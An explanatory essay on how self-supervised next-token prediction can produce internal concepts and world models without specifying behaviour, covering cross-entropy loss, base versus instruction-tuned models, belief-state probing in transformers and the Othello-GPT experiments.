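# Self-supervised prediction: concepts learned without specifying behaviour

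## What a prediction objective specifies and what it leaves open

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model on unlabelled data. The training program hides part of each example, such as the next word of a sentence, a patch of a photograph or the following second of a video, and the model predicts it from the rest. The hidden part is the correct answer, so nobody has to supply one. Large language models are first trained this way, and researchers now train models of video, proteins and DNA on the same principle.

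Nothing in the procedure specifies how a model should behave, but models trained this way are useful for translation, programming, answering questions and many other tasks that weren't specified in training. A common explanation is that they form concepts, internal stand-ins for things like grammar, distance or a speaker's mood, because these help prediction, and that the concepts are then useful for other purposes. Developers specify the behaviour afterwards, in further training. As LeCun (2022) points out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the idea that prediction can teach abstract concepts is decades old. In the same position paper, he also argues that goals built into a machine should drive its behaviour. Whether the success of prediction supports this second view is much less clear than it may seem.

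### The loss, in bits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, call it *p*, and charges a cost of −log₂ *p* bits. A correct word given probability 0.5 costs 1 bit. One given 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, and one given 0.01 costs 6.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would run up 15.6 bits every time. The average cost over a text of *N* tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

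$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. Training lowers this number. For each of the model's weights, the billions of adjustable values that determine its outputs, the program works out which way a small change would move the loss. It makes all those small changes at once and goes on to the next batch of text. This is next-token prediction, the self-supervised task of language models.

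Suppose a text records the tosses of a fair coin. A model that gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each has a loss of 1 bit per toss. A model that gives heads 0.9 has a loss of only 0.15 bits when heads comes up but 3.3 bits when tails does, for an average of 1.74. No model can average less than 1 bit per toss, however much it learns. For any text, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token really follows what came before. Real text also has a minimum average loss, but nobody knows its value. The objective fully specifies the ideal probabilities, but not how a model should compute them or what anyone should do with them.

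OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of successive models on the company's internal code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the figures are in natural-logarithm units, as is customary, each unit is 1.44 bits, and the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47% between the first model and the last. Prediction improved modestly while ability increased enormously. Pachocki grants that the loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. We can tell from a falling loss that a model has learned something, but we need other evidence to find out what.

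A program can list every possible next token in a text, but not every possible next second of a video. LeCun therefore defines self-supervised learning more broadly, as capturing how the parts of an input depend on each other. The system need only score a proposed completion *y* of an observed part *x*, giving a low "energy" *F*(*x*, *y*) if the two are compatible and a higher one if they are not. It may also predict an abstract representation of the missing part instead of its pixels, which is called latent prediction. The answers still come from the data, and the training includes no instruction about behaviour.

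### One prompt, two models

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns by prediction. It produces a base model. All later training that shapes behaviour is called fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares the base model GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version fine-tuned from it.

In an example OpenAI published, the prompt was to explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more prompts like it, about explaining the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6-year-old. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth.

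GPT-3 had done its task, since a lone request of that form could easily come from a worksheet or a list of exercises, and more exercises are a sensible forecast. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from safely doing what a user wants. The journalist Kelsey Piper ran a similar check on the older and much weaker GPT-2 for The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). Asked who was president in 1880, the base model continued with an invented sentence about a president who resigned under fire. When Piper added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, the model continued the text instead of following the instruction, producing a story about a Mrs Taylor and an old letter.

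To make InstructGPT, OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers written by people. People also ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 so that the reward model scored its outputs higher. OpenAI reports that this fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining, and infers that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It still changed behaviour enough that raters preferred a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to the base model with 175 billion.

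Piper draws nearly the opposite lesson, that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in AI comes from work after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on Pachocki's figures, offers recent support for this. It reports that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved a great deal through later training and the shift to step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning adds ability without lowering the loss. But OpenAI and Piper could both be right, because behaviour and concepts are different things. A model might learn metre in pretraining, for example, and learn through fine-tuning to answer in verse when told to.

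The two-stage picture is also a simplification because a base model already has many possible behaviours. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes next-token prediction on human writing as giving a model the ability to play many characters, and later training as making it good at playing one in particular, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues call this account the Persona Selection Model, and *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it as pretraining supplying the characters and later training selecting and refining one of them. If this account is right, pretraining has considerable influence over which characters are available but leaves the choice among them open. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats this as a danger, since an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may inherit values nobody intended, and it proposes shaping the assistant's character during pretraining itself.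 Developers who do that are specifying behaviour from the start, which makes the two stages less distinct.

### Four ways to specify behaviour

If prediction does not say what to do, something else must. LeCun lists four ways in which a designer can settle an agent's behaviour:

1. Program it. The designer writes a specific behaviour and the conditions that set it off.
2. Give an objective. The designer writes a function that scores situations, and the agent searches for actions that bring about good scores.
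3. Supervise directly. The agent observes what an expert does and trains itself to produce the same actions.
4. Infer an objective from experts. The agent observes experts, works out what they seem to be aiming at, and then pursues that.

LeCun uses "imitation learning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" to mean inferring an objective. "Imitation" more often refers to direct supervision, where the learner copies actions without having to work out their purpose. The difference matters when circumstances change. If the salt has been moved, a robot that copied a cook's movements will reach for the old spot, while one that inferred that the cook wanted salted soup can look for the salt. LeCun favours giving the learner an objective because he considers this simpler and more robust.

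Language models do not fit neatly into a single item because developers mix methods in practice. The demonstrations for InstructGPT were direct supervision. Its reward model resembles an inferred objective, though it was inferred from people's rankings rather than an expert's actions. Reinforcement learning then used the reward model as an objective. Anyone who claims that language models "have no objectives" needs to specify which part of the process they mean.

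Prediction is not on the list. In LeCun's design, it trains the part of the agent that forecasts the world. With human text, however, prediction is harder to separate from specifying behaviour, because a web page records what a person did at a keyboard. Predicting that person's next word is the same calculation as direct supervision with the writer as the expert, with the same inputs, targets and loss. A sceptic can therefore say that a base model's skills are copied behaviour, and that there is no need to suppose that concepts arose as a by-product. Good performance on text cannot answer this objection by itself. Evidence from inside the models can help, and so can evidence from data such as proteins, which don't record anyone's behaviour.

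### A loss is not a goal

Everything so far depends on a distinction that ordinary talk about AI tends to blur. A loss shapes what a system learns. A reward or a cost selects what it does. Both are numbers that some procedure pushes up or down, which is why people confuse them, but the procedures vary different things:

$$\text{learning: } \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{acting: } a^* = \arg\min_{a} C(\mathrm{Pred}(s,a))$$

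On the left, the training program varies the weights θ and keeps those that make the loss *L* small. On the right, an agent in situation *s* considers possible actions *a*, predicts the state each would lead to, and picks the action whose predicted state has the lowest cost *C*. The weights need not change during this search. *Planning as Descent* (2025) describes the same split for models based on LeCun's energies. Learning reshapes the energy function so that observed input-output pairs score low, and inference then searches for the lowest-scoring output without changing the function.

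Suppose a robot is deciding whether to roll across a hot plate. Its predictor forecasts scorched wheels, its cost function gives that outcome a bad score, and the robot drops the plan. Without the cost function, the forecast would be just as accurate, but the robot would have no basis for going round. If the predictor were damaged instead, the cost function would still penalise heat, but the robot couldn't tell which route leads to it.

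A system that learns by reducing prediction error need not have a drive to reduce it, and the difference affects behaviour. During pretraining, the text exists before the model predicts it. The model's output has no effect on what comes next in the training data, so the loss can fall only if the forecasts improve. An agent that can move about and has a drive to reduce its prediction error could more easily do so by sitting in a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected happens. People rarely choose this, although on a widely held view in neuroscience their brains learn by prediction all the time. They seek novelty, which makes their predictions worse for a while. They also dislike being confused, so they may have some wish for predictability among their other motives. Such a wish would influence their decisions and would exist in addition to the learning process that adjusts their brains.

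Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) makes a related distinction between the criterion that shapes a mind and what that mind thinks about or pursues. Evolution shaped human brains by their effect on reproduction, yet people don't think about reproduction when they do a sum, and a monk can choose celibacy. Similarly, a child practises addition partly because it predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", and the child ends up able to add. The analogy shows that a training criterion need not become a thought or aim in the system it trains, but not that it never does. It also doesn't show that prediction taught any particular model to add, since memorising a table of sums might have worked as well.

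Reinforcement learning is hard to place on either side of this line, because it also works by changing weights. But whereas a prediction loss compares a forecast with an existing answer, a reward scores the result of something the system did, and the system's actions affect what it learns from next. OpenAI used both at once to train InstructGPT, mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text with the ordinary prediction loss to stop the reward from eroding other skills. InstructGPT answers users without running the reward model, while in LeCun's design the cost runs inside the agent whenever it plans. An intrinsic objective in the full sense is a cost or reward like LeCun's, built into an agent, that the agent's actions serve. Whether training on a reward can leave a model with learned aims of its own is a separate question.

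### What would count as a concept

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that "world model" has no agreed meaning and defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world moves from state to state, built with limited computing power. More usefully, it distinguishes two traditions. Researchers in one judge a world model by how well it forecasts, while those in the other judge it by whether its internal state captures what is going on. A system can succeed by one standard and fail by the other. For example, a video generator may produce realistic predictions but lose track of an object that has gone behind a wall.

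A world model is an internal representation of the state of some domain and of how that state changes. The domain can be text or a game as well as a physical system. A concept is smaller than a world model, and is an internal variable that tracks a real distinction and that the model uses across different tasks.

Suppose a model is trained to predict the lines of bank statements, which list deposits, withdrawals and fees but print the balance only at the end of the month. The balance is the state of this domain, and the rule for change is that deposits add to it and withdrawals subtract from it. The model might track the balance and learn the concept "overdrawn", which would help it predict fees. It might instead rely on surface patterns, such as fees tending to follow several withdrawals in a row. The prediction loss does not directly distinguish the two. It favours tracking the balance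 only to the extent that this predicts better than the surface patterns do.

One sign that the model tracks the balance would be that the mid-month balance can be read from its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small classifier, to recover the balance from those activations. Since every transaction is in the input, a powerful enough probe could add them up itself even if the model had not. The probe therefore has to be simple, often just a weighted sum, and it should do better on the trained model than on an untrained one. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion work as well on base models as on versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the information was there before anyone specified behaviour. Equal probe scores don't show whether either model uses that information.

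To test whether a model uses a variable, an experimenter changes the variable in the model's activations and leaves the text unchanged. Suppose the true balance is 400 and the experimenter edits the activations so that the probe reads −40. If the model now forecasts an overdraft fee, it was relying on that variable. If the forecast doesn't change, the probe could read the balance but the model wasn't using it. To show that the model has a whole world model, the experimenter must also show that it updates the balance correctly. After a deposit of 100, the edited balance should become 60 and the model should stop forecasting fees.

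The model might also reuse what it has learned. With a few extra examples, it might learn to pick out customers who can afford a rent of 300, a task that was not part of its original training. If it learned this much faster than an untrained model, that would suggest that something useful had carried over, but would not show what. The evidence becomes strong if editing the same internal balance also changes the answers about rent, because both tasks then depend on the same variable.

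Studies seldom supply all of this for one variable. Results can also be partial, since a model might track the balance correctly up to a few thousand and rely on rough heuristics above that. It is therefore better to ask how widely a concept holds than whether a model has it.

LeCun hypothesises that a system trained to predict video would first learn edges, because neighbouring patches of an image can be predicted from each other. It would learn depth next, because depth is the simplest explanation of how a view changes when the camera moves. It would then learn about solid objects, their persistence when hidden, the difference between things that move by themselves and things that do not, and eventually gravity and momentum. The first part of the question is whether prediction alone yields concepts like these as variables that are readable, causally used and reusable.

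If the answer is yes, the second part of the question is what that implies for steering. The success of prediction might favour built-in objectives, because an objective can be simpler if it can refer to concepts the system has already learned. It might count against them, because developers have made very capable assistants with demonstrations and ratings, without needing to build in anything like hunger or curiosity. Or it might leave the matter open, if learned concepts are equally useful however developers specify the behaviour.

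## Theory: when lower prediction error requires concepts

A model's loss splits into a part that no model can avoid and a part that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The second part shows which distinctions a better predictor has to make, but not how a network will make them or whether it will learn to make them during training.

### The avoidable part of the loss

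Let *P* be the true probability that a token follows a given history, and *Q* the model's probability for the same token. Since −log *Q* equals −log *P* + log(*P*/*Q*), averaging over the data gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P[-\log_2 Q]}_{\text{expected loss}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P[-\log_2 P]}_{\text{entropy of the data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log_2 \tfrac{P}{Q}\right]}_{\text{divergence of the model}}$$

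The entropy depends only on the data. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the true ones after every history that occurs. In the earlier fair-coin example, 0.74 of the overconfident model's 1.74 bits were divergence.

A model with zero divergence must respond differently to any two histories that make different next tokens likely. It must also respond to differences that don't affect the next token but matter later. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that endlessly repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. A reader who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that a random bit comes next. A reader who sees 1 then 0 can't tell where in the pattern they are, so the next bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if that bit turns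 out to be 0, the first reader can be sure that another 0 follows, and the second can be sure of a 1. A predictor that treated the two histories alike could still predict the next bit as well as possible, but it would do worse on the bit after that, so a perfect predictor must carry, in some form, every difference between histories that affects what comes later.

### Two coins

Some of these distinctions concern things that never appear in the data. Suppose a source picks one of two coins with equal probability, then tosses that coin repeatedly. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin B with probability 0.1. The model receives only the results of the tosses.

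The sequence heads, heads, tails has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under coin A and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 under coin B. It is nine times as likely under A, so the right degree of belief in A after seeing it is 0.9. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A model that ignores the history can do no better than predict 0.5 for every flip, which gives a loss of 1 bit per flip. A model that updates its belief about which coin is being flipped soon becomes nearly certain, and its loss approaches the entropy of a 0.9 coin, about 0.47 bits per flip. Inferring the hidden coin therefore eventually lowers the loss by about 0.53 bits per flip, even though no label identifies the coin.

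However, a crude rule can achieve 60% of the possible reduction in loss without keeping a running estimate of the coin's bias. A model that looks only at the previous toss and gives the same side a probability of 0.82 has an average loss of 0.68 bits per toss. A model needs more than such rules only to get close to the minimum loss.

### Belief states inside transformers

The running estimate of the coin is a simple case of a belief state: the probabilities of a source's possible hidden states, given the tokens so far. ("Belief" is a technical name for these numbers.) Shai and colleagues asked whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, come to contain them. Their sources were hidden Markov models, which have a few hidden states and, at each step, emit a token and move to a new state with fixed probabilities. If the row of numbers η is the current belief and the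 next token is *x*, the correct new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source, starting in one state, emits *x* and moves to another. The denominator rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1.

One source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state it is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Plotting the belief after every possible sequence of tokens produces a fractal, which anyone who knows the source can draw before training a network. The researchers trained a small transformer only to predict the next token. They then used linear regression to look for the belief in the network's 64 final-layer activations, and found the fractal in a plane within the activation space.

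Regression can find shapes that aren't really there, so the controls matter. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared in the 80% of the data that the regression had not used. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fractal collapsed to a point.

Mess3 can't show whether the network represents beliefs or only its own output, because the next-token probabilities in Mess3 already determine the belief. A second source emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (an R², or share of variation accounted for, of 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-token probabilities (0.31). The network had therefore kept information about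 tokens beyond the next one. This information was spread over several layers, and no single layer contained all of it.

The equation updates the belief one token at a time, whereas a transformer processes all positions in parallel and uses a mechanism called attention to gather information from earlier tokens. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 computes the belief. Attention adds up one correction per earlier token. Each correction points towards a corner of the belief triangle and shrinks exponentially with the token's distance. The sums form a fractal with the wrong shape, which the next part of the network bends into roughly the right one. Piotrowski and colleagues derived this first shape in advance by modifying the belief equation to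 fit what attention can do.

All of these networks learned from a single artificial source. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested six pretrained language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, without training them further. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them invented for the study. The language models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and source. Editing the activations to encode a different belief shifted the forecasts to match it, but substituting random beliefs had no such effect.

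The edits add causal evidence to the probe results, but that evidence has gaps. Probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences with only short-range patterns, so the raw scores overstate what the models learned. The edits may have worked only by changing the part of the belief that determines the next token. The researchers also chose sources with little randomness, which the models already predicted well.

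Natural text is harder to test because nobody knows its true hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) therefore adds a known one. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the program moved to a neighbouring one about every 20 tokens. A probe on a new transformer, trained only on the resulting text, recovered the ideal belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. But the R² was 0.41 on the same documents for a comparison network whose training text had jumped between directions at random. Most of the score therefore reflects recognising the current state, and only about 0.08 reflects having learned how the state changes. The transformer's average activations for the eight states are better evidence for the ring,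 because they fit a circle better in the correct order than in any of the 2,519 alternatives.

### What the lowest loss leaves open

A perfect predictor has to distinguish two histories only if they imply different probabilities for what follows. With the two coins, only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters, so a single head leaves exactly the same belief as heads, heads, tails, and the network can discard the order. If there were two coins with a 0.9 chance of heads, one silver and one copper, telling them apart would not lower a network's prediction error. People may care about many distinctions that don't affect a model's data.

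The loss also constrains a network's outputs, not its mechanisms. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit source perfectly, but its belief states can't be read out linearly. So training tends to find the linear geometry, but low loss doesn't require it. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They define a belief state as any summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does. A network that must compress the past into a fixed-size memory needs such a summary, but a transformer can look up old tokens, so next-token training alone doesn't guarantee that it will form one. They encourage it to do so by also training the network to predict its own next internal state.

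The theory also does not cover histories that never occur in training. Divergence is an average over the training data, so it cannot distinguish two models that agree on all of that data but disagree everywhere else. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that analysing an ideal predictor does not show how a network will generalise to sequences held out of training. Predicting that has to rely on the network's architecture or the way it learns.

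Learning a rare distinction barely lowers the average loss. If a distinction matters once in a million tokens and saves 5 bits when it does, ignoring it raises the average loss by 0.000005 bits per token. This is true even of a dangerous drug interaction, because the loss weights a distinction by how often it matters, not by how important it is to people.

### Interventions and agents

Passive data are also limited because correlations are usually compatible with more than one causal story, and a predictor can match them perfectly without having the right one. More passive data will not generally fix this. For example, if a log shows that a town's street lights are on exactly when it is dark, it supports equally good predictions from darkness to lights and from lights to darkness. The log doesn't show whether switching the lights on at noon would darken the sky. Text is a partial exception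 because people write about what happened when they intervened. A model can learn from those reports, but what it learns depends on what people tried and wrote down.

Two theorems derive causal or predictive models from competence, but both assume much more than low loss. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision, which is then scored. Someone intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable or adding noise to it, and tells the agent about the change. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible. If regret stays low after every such intervention and every random mixture of them, then for almost all tasks the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. The reconstruction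 is exact when regret is zero. As regret grows, its errors grow in proportion and it may miss weak causal links. The proof varies the mixture of interventions to find the points where the best decision changes, and derives the causal model from those points.

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had a treatment with various effects and side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

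The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and that the decision doesn't change the environment. Classifying an image counts as such a decision, so a predictor could qualify as an "agent". But the theorem also requires low regret under interventions, which rules out an ordinary base model. Pretraining measures prediction error on the data as they come, and low error there doesn't guarantee good decisions after someone has changed how the data arise.

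The other theorem is about agents in the everyday sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from each other, and with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent receives a goal made up of as many as *n* steps. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

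$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent receives goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. Its choice shows which is more achievable, much as a gambler's choice between two bets reveals something about the odds. For a perfect agent with *n* = 101, the error on a transition with probability 0.5 is at most 0.07. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so even a very capable agent may be wrong about rare events.

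Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next outcome without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. This doesn't imply that next-token predictors have no world model. Recovering probabilities from an agent's actions is informative because the agent outputs only actions, whereas a predictor outputs probabilities directly. A predictor is therefore a model of its data by construction, and the open question is whether it also models whatever produced the data. The theorem can't answer that, because a base model has no assigned goals and a low loss doesn't limit its failure rate at any goal. If developers fine-tune a base model into an agent that meets the theorem's conditions, that agent must encode a world model, but the theorem doesn't show which stage of training supplied it or whether the agent uses it to plan.

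### Shortcuts from correct prefixes

The arguments so far are about what a near-perfect predictor must contain, but training might not produce one. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, begin with a familiar complaint that small errors add up when a model writes. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of at least one mistake. They consider this a problem of execution, which checking and backtracking could fix. They worry instead about learning, because during training the model predicts each token of an answer after seeing the correct earlier tokens, which can reveal too much of the answer.

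The task uses a graph shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start (the centre) and a goal at the tip of one arm. It must write out the path from the start to the goal. Working backwards from the goal makes this easy, since only one path leads back to the centre.

In training, however, the model sees the correct path up to each node it has to predict. To predict the third node, it only has to find the second in the list and copy the node connected to it. This shortcut works for every node except the first one after the centre, where the path could go down any arm and the model has to look ahead. Predicting the other nodes could have taught the model to trace the path step by step, but the shortcut already predicts them. The model therefore has to learn the whole backwards search from a single token,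 and getting only part of the search right doesn't reduce its error.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two sizes of transformer and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks chose an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time. When the experimenters supplied the first node of a wrong arm, the networks almost always followed that arm to its end, as expected if they had learned the shortcut. Training on reversed paths, where each step is a simple lookup, largely solved the problem. Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training helped on some of the easier graphs, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a later study of the same task, points out that this remedy did not work consistently.

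The result is consistent with the entropy argument. A perfect next-token predictor would get the first node right, while guessing among five arms adds 2.3 bits of loss. Lower loss on new graphs requires looking ahead, but the training procedure led the networks to a different solution. The task is also unusual in that the model must answer without writing out intermediate steps. If it wrote out the backwards search first, each next step would be easy, and Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that such steps can make hard problems learnable.

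### Would people recognise the concepts?

Even a successful predictor might divide up the world in ways that mean nothing to people. Identifiability results give conditions under which data and a training objective pin down the hidden variables, apart from differences in how a network encodes them. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove one for next-token prediction. They assume that hidden concepts with discrete values, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context *x* and the next token. The model's final-layer representation *f*(*x*) is then approximately

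$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

where the *c*ᵢ are all the possible combinations of concept values, and *A* and *b* are fixed. In other words, the final layer contains weighted sums of the log-probabilities of the concepts. That would help to explain why simple probes can often read a concept from a language model's activations, and why adding a fixed vector to them can change it.

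The result depends heavily on its conditions. The model must already match the true next-token probabilities, and its vocabulary must be varied enough. Context and next token together must almost determine the concepts. There must also be a suitable set of tokens that each, taken alone, give nearly the same concept probabilities. The two coins fail this last condition, since a single head puts the belief in coin A at 0.9 and a single tail puts it at 0.1. The conclusion also fails for them, because after a long run of heads, the log-odds of coin A keep growing, while the log-odds of heads on the next toss level off at those of a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads. A final layer with just enough room for the prediction therefore can't be a weighted sum of the log-beliefs. Ordinary words may come closer to meeting the last condition, because most of them fit many topics, but this is hard to check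 without already knowing the true concepts.

The theorem also assumes that human-interpretable concepts generate the text. If they do, prediction can recover them in mixed form, but a network won't necessarily represent them as separate variables, even though separate variables would be easier to reuse.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied this separation by running five hidden processes side by side and merging their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions of a network's activations. Tracking the five processes separately takes 10, and loses nothing if they are independent. The trained networks used about 11 dimensions and represented the processes in nearly perpendicular planes, even when they had ample room for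 the joint version. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate tracking less accurate. The networks still used about 10 dimensions early in training, and with heavier noise they used more only later.

The preference for separate parts can't come from the loss alone, since it appeared even where it made predictions worse. It seems to come from the networks and how they learn, which is encouraging for the idea that prediction produces reusable concepts. But the networks were small transformers trained on artificial data. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which extends the theory to processes that influence each other, has the same limitation. It identifies finding such separate beliefs in pretrained language models as the crucial next step.

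## Small artificial worlds where the right answer is known

The experiments with hidden Markov models worked because the researchers had written the source themselves and could calculate the correct belief at every step. Board games and street maps allow the same kind of check. Researchers record sequences of moves or turns from a world whose rules they fully know and train a network from scratch to predict the next one. They then test whether the network has recovered the world's state, such as the board position, and the rules by which it changes.

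If a network trained only to predict the records learns a model of the world behind them, then prediction was enough to produce that model. A failure is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the data, the encoding, the type of network or the amount of training rather than the prediction objective. Neither result shows what a large model does after training on varied text, which describes many worlds, most of them only in part.

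### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs placed many moves earlier, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 lies below B4. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, another from roughly 110,000 games between expert players. On new games, the move the model rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, against 93%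 for an untrained network. The researchers also trained on random games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate on test games was still 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

The random games also help answer the objection that a predictor only copies the behaviour in its data. Nobody was trying to win these games, so they contained no skill to copy, and predicting the next move well required working out which moves were legal.

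The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. One of their examples changes the disc on E6 from white to black:

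1. Give the network the first part of a game and run it as far as the fourth layer. The probe reads a white disc on E6.
2. Write down the desired board, which is the same except that E6 is black. Measure the probe's error ℓ against that board, and move the activations *x* in the direction that reduces it: *x*′ = *x* − α ∂ℓ/∂*x*, where α sets the size of the step. Repeat until the probe reads black.
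3. Run the next layer. It draws on the earlier moves, which still imply a white disc, and so partly undoes the change. Make the edit again, and do the same after every later layer.
4. Work out the legal moves on the altered board. If there are *N* of them, compare them with the network's *N* most probable moves, and count both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed.

Over 1,000 cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors when scored against the altered boards, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. These cases are more convincing because the network could not have memorised the moves for such a board from its training games. The test covered only the next move, not whether the network would then update an edited board correctly.

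### The right labels

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were correct for up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for probes that classified discs as black or white. Because the players alternate, a direction in the activations that represents "mine" corresponds to black on odd moves and white on even ones, so a weighted sum can't read off the colour from it.

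With the right labels, an edit needs no repeated adjustment against a probe. Adding a fixed "mine" direction to the activations at each layer changed the owner of a disc and left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction could also delete a disc. The network had a concept that people recognise at once, but an experimenter who tried only the obvious labels and a simple probe would have missed it.

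The network can also predict legal moves without its complete internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict the moves. But edits to the internal board still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network was using the board as well.

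These results come from a single small network, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with accuracies of up to 99%, and the features were very similar across models. The board representation therefore seems unlikely to be a quirk of one architecture.

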